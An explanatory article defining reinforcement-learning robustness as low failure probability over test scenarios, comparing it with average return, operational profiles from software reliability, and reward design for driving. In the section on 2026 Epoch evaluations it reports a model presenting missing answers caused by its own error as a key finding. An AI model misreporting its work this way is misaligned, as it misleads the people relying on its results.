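# Robustness in Reinforcement Learning as a Low Probability of Failure over Test Scenarios

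## What does it mean to define robustness by failure probability?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. Researchers have trained agents this way to walk, drive simulated cars and steer an underwater vehicle into a dock.

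A reinforcement learning agent can do well on nearly every attempt and still fall over or crash on a few. These rare failures hardly matter in a video game, but they may make a robot that shares a corridor with people unusable. Some researchers therefore judge an agent by how often it fails rather than by its average reward. By this definition, an agent is robust if it has a low probability of failure across the test scenarios.

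### Policies, returns and scenarios

The task of a robot that carries parcels along hospital corridors is normally described mathematically as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (where the robot is, how fast it moves, how far it leans), a set of actions (how hard to drive each wheel), the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action based on what the robot observes. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

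The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards. Suppose the robot earns 100 points on delivery and loses 1 point for every second on the way. Without discounting, a delivery that takes 40 seconds has a return of 60. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per second, the 100 points would count for about 67, since 0.99^40 is about 0.67.

Corridors differ in ways the delivery robot cannot control. Song and Schneider (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, represent all such factors as a scenario, written ψ, which the agent cannot fully observe. It might be an obstacle out of the line of sight or a fault inside the machine. Both the transition probabilities and the rewards can depend on ψ. For example, an engine with a failing fuel pump burns less fuel and delivers less thrust, which changes both the physics and any reward for saving fuel. For the delivery robot,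 let ψ be either "dry floor" or "wet floor". The same braking command stops the robot in half a metre on a dry floor and two metres on a wet one, and the robot may learn which floor it is on only when its wheels slip.

The expected return of policy π in scenario ψ is then

J_ψ(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_ψ(s_t, a_t) ]

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t and r_ψ is the reward function of that scenario. Ordinary training looks for the policy that solves

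maximise over π: Σ_ψ p_train(ψ) J_ψ(π)

Here p_train(ψ) is the probability of meeting ψ in training. If 95 training runs in 100 take place on dry floors, the dry-floor return gets a weight of 0.95 and the wet-floor return a weight of 0.05.

### From average return to success rate

Song and Schneider put a different objective beside this one. They define G_ψ(π) as 0 if the policy fails in scenario ψ and 1 otherwise, and they call a policy robust if it solves

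maximise over π: Σ_ψ p_test(ψ) G_ψ(π)

Under this definition, an agent fails if it does not reach the goal before using up a budget set by the user. Examples are a walking robot that falls before it reaches its target, a wheeled robot that hits a stationary object, and a robot arm whose accumulated reward is still below a threshold at a given time step. The failure probability is 1 minus the success rate, so maximising the success rate minimises the failure probability.

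The first difference between the two objectives is the quantity being averaged. Deliveries that take 40 and 55 seconds have returns of 60 and 45, but G is 1 for both. A robot that tips over after 10 seconds has a return of −10, and one that tips over after 50 seconds has a return of −50, but G is 0 for both. G gives no credit for extra speed once the robot has met the standard, so faster deliveries can't make up for a fall. The developer also has to include everything they care about in the definition of failure, because the objective ignores anything left out. For example, a robot that takes an hour to deliver each parcel gets a perfect score unless the budget rules that out.

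The weights on the scenarios also change. A developer can choose p_train to suit training, for example by making half the simulated corridors wet even if the real proportion is different. The test distribution p_test, however, has to represent the scenarios on which people will judge the policy, usually the ones it will meet in use. Song and Schneider rely on this difference when they keep the test objective fixed and look for training scenarios that help the policy meet it.

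A researcher can make either change without the other. Song and Schneider report both average reward and failure rate over the same test scenarios, and a higher average reward does not always come with a lower failure rate.

### When the outcome depends on chance

As written, G requires a policy to get the same result every time it runs in a given scenario, but often it doesn't. The robot may cross a wet floor safely nine times and slide into the wall on the tenth, because its sensors are noisy or its policy picks actions partly at random. The natural fix is to let G_ψ(π) be the probability that π succeeds in ψ, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

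Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, build this in from the start. They write X for the starting conditions of a run and Z for every other source of randomness in the agent and its environment. An experimenter can choose X but can neither see nor control Z. The function c(X, Z) is 1 if the run ends in a catastrophic failure and 0 if it does not, and the failure probability is its average:

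p = E[c(X, Z)]

In the simulated driving task, X is the shape of the track, and a failure is any collision with a wall. In the other task, a simulated humanoid has to stay standing. There, X is the humanoid's initial pose, and a failure is its head dropping below a set height.

The two formulations agree. For a fixed starting condition x, averaging over Z alone gives f(x), the probability of failure from x. Averaging f(x) over the starting conditions gives p. If x is written as ψ and the distribution of X as p_test, then G_ψ(π) is 1 − f(ψ), and Song and Schneider's sum is 1 − p.

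A robot's failure probability can depend heavily on how the scenarios are weighted. Suppose the delivery robot fails on 1% of its runs on dry floors and 20% on wet ones. With the training weights of 0.95 and 0.05, its failure probability is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20, or just under 2%. If the hospital mops often and 30% of real runs are on wet floors, the failure probability becomes 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 6.7%, even though the robot fails just as often on each kind of floor. A failure probability therefore depends on the definition of failure and the distribution of scenarios as well as the policy, and it is close to meaningless when reported without them.

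The modeller partly decides what belongs to the scenario and what is left to chance. The position of a puddle, for example, can be part of ψ or left to chance in Z. Moving it from one to the other leaves p unchanged as long as the distribution of puddle positions stays the same, but it changes what a tester can deliberately set and repeat. Song and Schneider put a great deal into ψ by replacing the output of the simulator's random number generator with a stored sequence, so that the sequence of obstacles, or the timing and severity of a motor fault, becomes part of the scenario. Uesato and colleagues put only the starting conditions into X and leave the rest to Z.

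The failure probability is also per run, so a small value can still mean frequent failures when there are many runs. A robot that fails on 1% of its runs and makes 100 independent runs a day has a 63% chance of failing at least once on a given day.

### Why most papers optimise something else

Most research on robust reinforcement learning doesn't minimise the probability of failure over test scenarios, even if failure is what people worry about. Song and Schneider's explanation is that the test distribution and what counts as failure are specific to each problem, so most papers use J_ψ(π) and p_train(ψ) instead.

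This seems right as a description of research practice. A public benchmark comes with a reward function and a scenario generator, so two groups can compare returns on it without agreeing on anything else. A failure criterion, however, has to be justified for each use. A hospital robot that arrives ten minutes late has probably failed if it is carrying a blood sample, but probably hasn't if it is carrying clean laundry. The share of wet floors also has to be established for each use, and somebody would have to count them.

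Convenience is a reason to use average return, but it doesn't make average return a better measure of robustness. Return is also less neutral than it looks, because someone chose the 100 points for a delivery, the 1 point for each second, and the mix of training scenarios before the researcher downloaded the benchmark.

### The operational profile

Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier. Any sizable program accepts far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test, and changing a single bit can turn an input that works into one that doesn't. The engineers therefore began to sample inputs as users would, instead of trying to cover them all. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traces the concept to a 1987 book on software reliability by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto. The concept was meant to make testing as realistic as possible, so that the measurements would reflect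 real use.

*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines runs, failures and operational profiles for software in a way that applies almost unchanged to reinforcement learning. A run turns a set of inputs into a set of outputs. A failure occurs when the outputs of a run do not meet the requirements, including when they arrive too late. The operational profile specifies the inputs and their relative frequencies. Before reliability is measured, Musa and Ackerman want testers to decide which failures are significant, what the operational profile is, and what failure rate is acceptable at what level of confidence. The first two decisions give the failure criterion and p_test. Testers then select cases in proportion to the profile and continue until they have enough statistical evidence that the software meets the target. Musa and Ackerman count failures per hour of processor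 time, which suits a telephone exchange that runs continuously. A reinforcement learning task usually has a beginning and an end, so counting failures per run is more natural.

A count of repaired bugs is a poor measure of how often users will see a failure, which is a reason to weight bugs by use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults Adams recorded belonged to a class that caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. As an illustration, Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

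In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for suppliers of the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) describe statistical testing, in which a random process produces test cases with the probabilities they would have in actual use. In their view, only this kind of testing gives a direct estimate of reliability.

Zhao writes the measure for a simple program as the probability of dangerous failure on demand, a demand being one request for the program to do its job:

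PFD = Σ_x P_op(x) O(x, f(x))

P_op is the operational profile, f(x) is now the program's response to demand x, and O, the oracle, is 1 if that response is a dangerous failure and 0 otherwise. Replacing x with ψ, P_op with p_test and O with 1 − G gives the complement of Song and Schneider's objective. They cite none of the software reliability literature and seem to have arrived at the formula on their own, which is mild evidence that it is the obvious way to express how often a system will fail.

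Reliability engineers deliberately applied this definition to learned systems. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the probability that a classifier mislabels the next random input as the average of a misclassification indicator over the operational profile. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) then applies the same definition to reinforcement learning, using the distribution of starting states as the profile. The table shows the second paper's comparison of three kinds of system, with a last row from Zhao's later article.

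| System | What varies at random | Failure | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional safety software | The demand on the software | A failure that affects safety | Probability of failure per demand |
| Image classifier | The image | A wrong label that affects safety | Probability of misclassification per image |
| Reinforcement learning controller | The starting state | A hazard such as a crash | Probability of a crash per starting state |
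| Language model service | The user's task, perhaps over several turns | For example, an unsafe response or an unresolved task | Failure probability per task |

Dong and colleagues assessed a controller that steers a small underwater vehicle into a docking cage in a water tank. They divided the possible starting states into small regions, multiplied the probability of starting in each region by the probability of failure from there, and added the products. To decide whether a region was safe, they computed bounds on every path the vehicle might take from it and treated even a possible collision as unsafe, so their estimates were more pessimistic than those from simply sampling runs. The policy's reliability was still low, which they attributed to training that rewarded quick docking but did not account for safety.

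For language models, the profile has come to describe the user. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a vendor, who may want reliability across all domains, from a Python developer, who cares about Python. Zhao reports from that work that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The weighted average is about 87% for a user who draws nine questions in ten from the easier set, and about 59% for one who draws nine in ten from the harder set. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the approach to systems of several cooperating models and writes the profile as a list of probabilities, one for each kind of demand.

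These engineers call their measure reliability, and they mostly use "robustness" for something else. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that exact definitions of robustness vary in research on classifiers, but share the idea that small changes to an input should not change the label. A classifier can be completely robust in this sense without being reliable. Zhao and colleagues imagine one that answers "dogs" to every picture, which is useless even though no disturbance will ever change its output. Song and Schneider's robustness is therefore what a reliability engineer would call reliability.

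In reinforcement learning, "robustness" very often means a worst-case guarantee. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines the aim of robust methods as finding the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable conditions in a specified set. If that set contains a dry floor and a wet floor, and a robot does worse on the wet one, its score is its expected return on the wet floor, however rarely the floor is wet.

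## Why can a policy with a higher return fail more often?

Average return depends on both how often a policy succeeds and how well it does when it succeeds. A policy that does slightly better than another on every ordinary run can therefore have a higher average return even if it fails many times as often.

### Two policies for the delivery robot

Suppose the hospital must choose between two policies for its delivery robot. Policy A drives fast, and policy B slows down before corners. A delivery earns 100 points under A and 96 under B, and a run that ends in a fall earns 20 points for the distance covered. The robot never falls on a dry floor under either policy. On wet floors, it falls in half its runs under A and in 1% of them under B.

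| | Policy A (fast) | Policy B (careful) |
|---|---|---|
| Return when it succeeds | 100 | 96 |
| Return when it fails | 20 | 20 |
| Failure probability, 5% wet floors (training) | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| Average return, 5% wet floors (training) | 98.0 | 95.96 |
| Failure probability, 30% wet floors (test) | 15% | 0.3% |
| Average return, 30% wet floors (test) | 88.0 | 95.77 |

With the training mix, A's return is about 2 points higher than B's, but A fails 50 times as often. Over 1,000 runs, A falls about 25 times and loses 80 points each time, or 2,000 points in total. B hardly ever falls, but it scores 4 points less than A on nearly every run, or about 4,000 points less in total.

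Ranking policies by failure probability instead of return makes B the better policy, even if floors are still wet in only 5% of runs. B fails less often than A however rarely the floors are wet, as long as they sometimes are. Raising the share of runs with wet floors to 30% also makes B better, even if the hospital still ranks policies by return, because B overtakes A on return at about 10%.

Accurate scenario weights therefore don't always solve the problem. If the hospital's floors really are wet 5% of the time, as they are in training, A still has the higher return.

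Whether A is the wrong choice depends on how bad a fall is. A loses 80 points when it falls, and a slower delivery loses 4, so one fall counts about as much as 20 slower deliveries. A hospital that agrees with that rate should choose A and accept the falls. Most hospitals probably wouldn't agree, but the person who wrote the reward may never have considered the rate, because it follows from separate decisions about points for speed and distance.

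### When return and failure rate agree

If a policy earns S on every success and F on every failure, and fails with probability p, its average return is

J = F + (S − F)(1 − p)

Now compare two policies that earn the same F when they fail. A has the higher return exactly when

(S_A − F) / (S_B − F) > (1 − p_B) / (1 − p_A)

The left side is the difference between A's returns for a success and a failure, divided by the same difference for B. The right side is B's success rate divided by A's. For the delivery robot, the left side is 80/76, or about 1.053. The right side is about 1.025 with 5% wet floors, so A has the higher return, and about 1.173 with 30% wet floors, so B has the higher return.

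If S is the same for both policies, the left side is 1 and the policy that fails less always has the higher return. Rankings by return and by failure probability are therefore certain to match if every success has one fixed return, every failure has one smaller fixed return, and both averages use the same scenario weights. Most benchmarks don't meet this condition because they also reward speed, fuel savings or smooth movement. The two rankings may still agree on a particular pair of policies, but that has to be checked.

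As policies improve, the right side gets closer to 1, and a smaller bonus is enough to outweigh the failures. Suppose A fails in 1% of runs and B in 0.1%, and B still earns 96 for a success. A then needs about 0.7 more points per success to have the higher return. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.01%, A needs about 0.07 more points, although it still fails ten times as often. Return is therefore least useful for comparing fairly reliable policies, which are the ones a developer might consider deploying.

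### A lander that saves fuel

LunarLander is a common benchmark in which a simulated spacecraft must land on a pad. Song and Schneider modified it so that one of the engines can lose up to 40% of its thrust at a random moment. If every engine works, the best policy is to wait until the last moment and then fire the main engine at full thrust, because this uses the least fuel. But if the main engine has lost thrust, the lander may not be able to slow down in time. A more robust policy descends slowly enough throughout to allow for a fault.

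In the standard version of the task, described in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a crash subtracts 100 points, a safe landing adds 100, and each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3. The 200-point difference between landing and crashing equals the penalty for about 667 frames of main-engine fire. But a policy that saves 10 frames on every landing gains 3 points per run. Counting only fuel and the landing and crash scores, that gain offsets 1.5 extra crashes in every 100 landings.

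Song and Schneider compared nine training methods on this task and four others. The baseline for LunarLander was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that maximises return. Their own method, genetic curriculum, trains the policy on scenarios where it currently fails. The table gives some of their results, with standard errors across repeated training runs.

| Task | Training method | Average return | Failure rate |
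|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | SAC | 265.3 ± 1.9 | 5.19% ± 1.20 |
| LunarLander | Action-robust training (PRMDP) | 260.7 ± 2.3 | 2.24% ± 0.90 |
| LunarLander | Risk-averse adversarial training (RARARL) | 272.3 ± 0.8 | 4.33% ± 0.88 |
| LunarLander | Genetic curriculum | 272.8 ± 0.3 | 0.64% ± 0.02 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | SAC | 291.8 ± 17.4 | 10.20% ± 0.71 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | Self-paced learning | 305.9 ± 0.5 | 20.87% ± 7.40 |
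| BipedalWalkerHardcore | Genetic curriculum | 304.3 ± 1.7 | 3.96% ± 0.37 |

On LunarLander, genetic curriculum raised the average return by about 3% over SAC and cut the failure rate to about an eighth. The reward did register the improvement. Under the standard scoring, 4.55 fewer crashes per 100 landings are worth about 9 points per landing, and the return rose by 7.5. But a policy could also gain 7.5 points by firing the main engine for 25 fewer frames per landing, without avoiding a single crash, and a developer who saw only the returns could not tell which had happened. (The 3% doesn't mean much in itself. Adding 100 points to every run would turn it into 2% without changing anything the lander does.)

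The clearest comparison in these results is between genetic curriculum and risk-averse adversarial training, in which a second agent disturbs the lander's actions. Their returns differ by half a point, which is within the error, but the adversarially trained policies crashed nearly seven times as often. Action-robust training, which also adds disturbances to the actions, had a lower return than SAC but failed less than half as often. The evidence for this second comparison is weaker, since the gap in return is only about one and a half standard errors and the gap in failures about two. On two of the other tasks, some methods with higher returns also failed more often, but the differences are too small to tell from noise.

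Return still separates good policies from very bad ones. The three methods with the lowest returns on LunarLander also had the three highest failure rates, in the same order. The rankings by return and by failure rate differ among the better methods, as one would expect from the inequality.

According to Song and Schneider, large rewards from the many good runs outweigh the bad rewards from the few failures. They saw the same effect during training, when the failure rate kept falling but the reward improved little. A developer who stops training once the return levels off may therefore stop too early. Choosing between finished policies by return may also miss the policy that fails least. One of the nine methods trains several agents at once, and Song and Schneider reported results for the one with the highest reward, so another agent from the same run may have failed less.

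### A result that needs caution

The results on BipedalWalkerHardcore may show a larger reversal. In this benchmark, a two-legged robot has to cross a random course of stairs, pits and walls without falling. Self-paced learning, which moves gradually from scenarios the agent handles well towards the full range, had a slightly higher return than genetic curriculum but failed in 20.9% of scenarios, compared with 4.0% for genetic curriculum. If these figures are right, self-paced learning had the highest return of all nine methods but failed about twice as often as plain SAC.

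But these figures are hard to reconcile with the scoring. According to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, a robot earns a little over 300 points for covering the whole course and loses 100 for falling. If the robots that fell got halfway on average, they would have scored about 50 points each. The successful runs under self-paced learning would then need to average about 373 points to bring the overall mean to 305.9. The same calculation for genetic curriculum gives a more plausible 315.

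The standard errors are also inconsistent. Song and Schneider trained only three policies per method on the bipedal tasks, compared with ten elsewhere, because each took one to two weeks. The failure rate of the self-paced policies has a standard error of 7.4 percentage points, so the three policies failed at very different rates. If each failure lowered the return by 100 points, the standard error of the return should be around 7 points, but the reported one is less than half a point.

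One possible explanation is that some robots ran out of time near the end of the course. Such a robot keeps its points for distance and avoids the penalty for falling, so it could count as a failure while losing very little return. Since we don't know how the robots failed, it's safer to base the argument on LunarLander, where each method had ten training runs and the numbers make sense. The difference in return on the bipedal task is also within the error.

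### The spread that an average hides

Another response to the problem is to keep the return but also report how much it varies from run to run. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) gives the example of a robot that makes breakfast. One policy cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, or about one day a week. Another makes a slightly less good breakfast every day. The two policies can have the same expected return, but most people would prefer the second.

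Flageat and colleagues call a policy reproducible if it gets similar results when it runs many times. To measure this, they use the median absolute deviation (MAD): take the median return, work out how far each run's return is from it, and take the median of those distances. They then combine the spread with the average in a lower confidence bound,

LCB(π) = P − ασ

where P is the average return, σ is the spread, and α is a number the user chooses. With α at 0 this is just the average return, and a larger α puts more weight on consistency.

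They tested the measures on simulated walking robots, running each trained policy 256 times. On a robot called Ant, with random noise added to its actions, SAC had the highest average return of the four algorithms compared, at 6,752, but also the widest spread, with a MAD of 119. Evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying random changes to its weights, averaged 4,349 with a MAD of only 0.87. A variant that also trained for consistency averaged 4,790 with a MAD of 0.55. By these figures, a user who sets α above about 17 should prefer the variant to SAC, even though its average return is nearly 30% lower.

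A policy with a narrow spread of returns can still fail often. When Flageat and colleagues added noise to the policy's weights instead, the consistent variant reliably made almost no progress, with a MAD of 0.00 and an average return of about 6.

The MAD can also miss rare failures completely. With 5% wet floors, delivery policy A earns exactly 100 points in 97.5% of its runs. Its median return is 100, and more than half its runs equal the median, so its MAD is zero. B's MAD is also zero, so the lower confidence bound equals the average return for both policies, and A ranks higher however large α is. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because a few unusual runs hardly affect it. This makes the estimate more stable, but it also makes the MAD unsuitable for detecting rare failures, since they are unusual runs.

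The standard deviation, which they also tried, works better here. It is about 12.5 for A and 1.7 for B, so B has the higher bound when α is above about 0.19. But the standard deviation also penalizes a policy for finishing some routes faster than others, which no one would call a failure. Measures of spread are most useful when no one has defined what counts as a failure, since otherwise it's simpler to count the failures.

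### High grades and no finished tasks

Evaluations of language models in 2026 showed a similar gap between an average grade and a success rate. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, building data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help.

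*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met, on average, 65% of the requirements that Epoch's graders would also apply to an employee's work. But all of that work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

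In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others on real Epoch tasks. None of the six met the standard for an employee either, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

The choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. In the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The model therefore got no credit for being able to do this task.

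A model can earn a high average grade and still complete very few tasks, because a task succeeds only if every requirement is met. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would still complete only 36% of such tasks. Real requirements aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several at once, but the general pattern also appears on real benchmarks. AA-Briefcase is a set of 91 long office tasks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of requirements of any model but met all of them on just 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

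Delivery policy A scored higher because of extra points on successful runs, whereas these models got all or nearly all of their points for work that failed, which corresponds to a high F in the formula for J. A reward for partial progress can therefore give a fairly high average return to a policy that never completes its task. This matters less when a person will check and repair the result, because a report that meets 65% of the requirements may save that person time. But as Hong and colleagues point out, the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones, so the missing 35% could be most of the work.

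## Can failure probability be written as a reward?

If every successful run gets the same total reward and every failed run gets the same lower total, the reward ranks policies by how often they fail. The simplest such reward is −1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that doesn't.

### Minus one for a failed run

Suppose every run lasts T steps. The agent receives −1 at the step where it first fails and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. The return of a run is then minus the failure indicator. Since the average of an indicator is a probability, the expected return in scenario ψ is

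J_ψ(π) = −P(π fails in ψ)

and averaging over the test distribution gives

Σ_ψ p_test(ψ) J_ψ(π) = −p

where p is the failure probability. A policy that maximises this return therefore minimises the failure probability, and the two measures rank all other policies in the same order too. In a task of fixed length, robustness in Song and Schneider's sense is a special case of expected return, with a particular reward, no discounting and the test distribution as the weights.

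This only works if each run has at most one penalty. Otherwise a robot that scrapes the wall 20 times loses 20 points, and the return measures scrapes instead of failed runs. The state also has to contain the information needed to tell whether a run has failed. If the delivery robot fails by missing a deadline, its position and speed are not enough to work out the reward, so the designer has to add a clock to the state.

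### What discounting does to late failures

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a discount factor γ below 1, so a penalty of 1 for failing at step t lowers the return by only γ^t. With γ at 0.99, certain failure at step 500 lowers the expected return by 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. A 1% chance of failing at the first step lowers it by 0.01. The policy that always fails therefore has a higher expected return than the one that succeeds 99 times in 100, just because it fails later.

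The discounted penalty equals the probability of failing before an imaginary safe stop that has a 1% chance of occurring at each step. This stop comes after about 100 steps on average. Only 0.66% of runs would reach step 500, so a failure there adds little to the penalty.

A higher discount factor γ helps, but the closer the policies' failure probabilities are, the higher it must be. Suppose one policy fails only at the first step and another only at step 500. If the second fails twice as often, γ has to be above about 0.9986 to rank them correctly. If it fails 10% more often, γ has to be above about 0.9998.

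When every run has the same length, the designer can also delay the −1 until the last step. Every failure is then discounted by the same factor, γ^T, which doesn't affect the comparison between policies. But discounting shrinks the penalty to 0.0066 in a 500-step run, and the training algorithm must determine which of the 500 actions caused the failure.

### Runs that never end

The penalty can't be held back until the last step if there is no last step. For example, a controller for a hospital's ventilation may run until someone replaces it, and the hospital wants to know whether the controller will ever fail. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies two goals for tasks with no last step. A reach goal requires the agent to eventually reach a target state, and a safety goal requires it never to leave a set of safe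 states. In both cases, a policy's score is the probability that an infinite run meets the goal.

They proved that no discounted reward can replace these goals in every environment. For some small set of states and actions, every choice of reward and discount factor has transition probabilities under which a policy is optimal for the reward but not for the goal. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history of the run.

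The proof for reach goals uses a choice between two actions. The first leads to the target or to a dead end, and the second leads to a waiting state. In the initial environment, the first action always reaches the target and the agent never leaves the waiting state, so a suitable reward must give the first action a higher return by some margin. In a second environment, the first action misses the target with a small probability, and the agent moves from the waiting state to the target with a tiny probability at each step. Over an unlimited run, the second action now reaches the target with probability 1 and the first doesn't. But discounting makes the return depend mostly on the early steps, which are almost the same in both environments. If both probabilities are small enough, the first action still has the higher return.

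For example, suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. If the first action succeeds immediately 90% of the time, it earns 0.9 on average. The second action always succeeds eventually, but it earns only about 0.09 on average if the agent leaves the waiting state with probability 0.001 per step.

The theorem assumes that the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Alur and colleagues describe earlier methods that do preserve the optimum if the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on those probabilities.

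They also show that the long-run average reward per step, with no discounting, can express both reach and safety goals exactly. For a reach goal, the agent gets 1 at every step once it has reached the target. Its average tends to 1 in runs that reach the target and stays at 0 in the others, so the expected average is the probability of success. For a safety goal, the agent gets 1 at every step until it leaves the safe states, and 0 from then on.

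Even if the right objective can be written down, it may not be learnable. A learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct" if, with high probability, it outputs only a limited number of policies that fall short of the best one by more than a chosen margin. The limit may depend on the size of the problem and the accuracy required, but not on the transition probabilities. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues proved that none exists for safety goals.

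Two environments with the same two actions show why. In each environment, one action is safe and the other has a tiny chance of failure at every step, but the safe action in one is the risky action in the other. For any proposed limit on the number of samples, that chance can be so small that the learner will almost certainly see no failures and so can't tell which environment it is in. Yet over an infinite run, even a one-in-a-billion chance per step makes failure certain, so a good policy for one environment is bad for the other.

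All of these theorems are about unlimited runs. In a run of 500 steps, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step adds up to only 0.05%, so a learner that misses it does only slightly worse. Most benchmark tasks end, and for those the undiscounted reward of −1 is enough. The ranking error from discounting can still occur in tasks that end, since it took only 500 steps to appear.

Eventual discounting is a compromise for long tasks. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) discusses it for tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "reach the green area and never enter the blue one". It applies the discount only when the agent visits a state that counts towards completing the task. The loss in success probability is then at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest average number of such visits that any policy makes in failed runs. At a γ of 0.99, 2 log(1/γ) is about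 0.02. If the task is just to reach a target, failed runs contain no such visits, so the loss is zero. Jackermeier and Abate still chose to discount every step in their own method, because eventual discounting gives the same return to a robot that arrives in a minute and one that arrives in a month, and they were willing to give up a little success probability for speed.

No notation for objectives can express every objective. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of them and finds, for example, that temporal logic and long-run average rewards can each express tasks that the other can't. The paper compares the full rankings of policies that each notation can produce, because training often fails to find the best policy, and then the order of the others matters.

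### Adding a penalty to an existing reward

Most developers keep a reward that also covers speed or fuel, and subtract a penalty K for each failure. The objective becomes J − Kp, and a policy B that fails less than A ranks above it when

K > (J_A − J_B) / (p_A − p_B)

For the hospital's fast and careful delivery policies, with 5% wet floors, this is 2.04 divided by 0.0245, or about 83. A fall that used to earn 20 points would now have to earn about −63.

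That penalty is right only for those two policies. If better training brings their failure rates down to 0.1% and 0.01%, and successful deliveries still earn 100 and 96 points, the penalty has to exceed about 4,400. The required penalty grows as the gap in failure rates shrinks, so a developer who sets it before training can't know whether it is large enough.

A very large penalty for failure would make the ranking depend almost entirely on failures, with the original reward breaking ties. But it would also make returns very noisy. With a penalty of 4,400 and a failure rate of 0.1%, the penalties alone give the return a standard deviation of about 139 points, while the two policies' returns from successful deliveries differ by 4 points.

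*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) gives a current example from driving. The reward covers 32 steps at a time, or 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or leaves the road by more than half a metre, the return for the whole stretch is −5. Otherwise, it is the discounted sum of the rewards for progress, comfort and so on. Since −5 replaces the entire sum, the return is the same whether the car collides at the beginning or the end of the stretch. The car also loses any reward it might have earned afterwards, so the effective penalty depends on how much reward the rest of the drive would have brought.

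### Would the car rather crash than stay parked?

If the penalty for crashing is too small, a reward function can give a crash a higher return than safer behavior. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed eight simple checks for mistakes of this kind in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars. One check compares a successful drive, a car that stays safely parked, and a drive that ends in a crash, which nearly everyone would rank in that order from best to worst. Of the nine reward functions they could check, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

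A second check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. If the returns are in the right order, there is some probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G_parked = p G_success + (1 − p) G_crash

Solving for p gives

p = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash)

This is the indifference point. A car gets a higher return by driving than by staying parked only if it succeeds more often than p. Knox and colleagues converted the indifference point into kilometres per crash to compare it with human drivers. A driver who succeeds with probability p completes p/(1 − p) drives on average before each crash, and the distance follows from the length of the drives. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk teenager for driving to be better than staying parked.

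Later reviews of driving rewards found similar problems. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen papers that subtract a fixed, hand-chosen number for any collision, so the penalty is the same for hitting a pedestrian at speed as for a bump in a car park. They repeat the warning that a car stuck behind an obstacle may earn more reward by hitting it, because the penalties for lack of progress can add up to more than the penalty for a crash. They also call for a standard way to validate rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers papers that use the CARLA driving simulator and sorts their reward terms by purpose. One term is a small bonus for every step without a collision. Like discounting, it favours a late crash over an early one, and a car that stays parked receives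 the bonus at every step.

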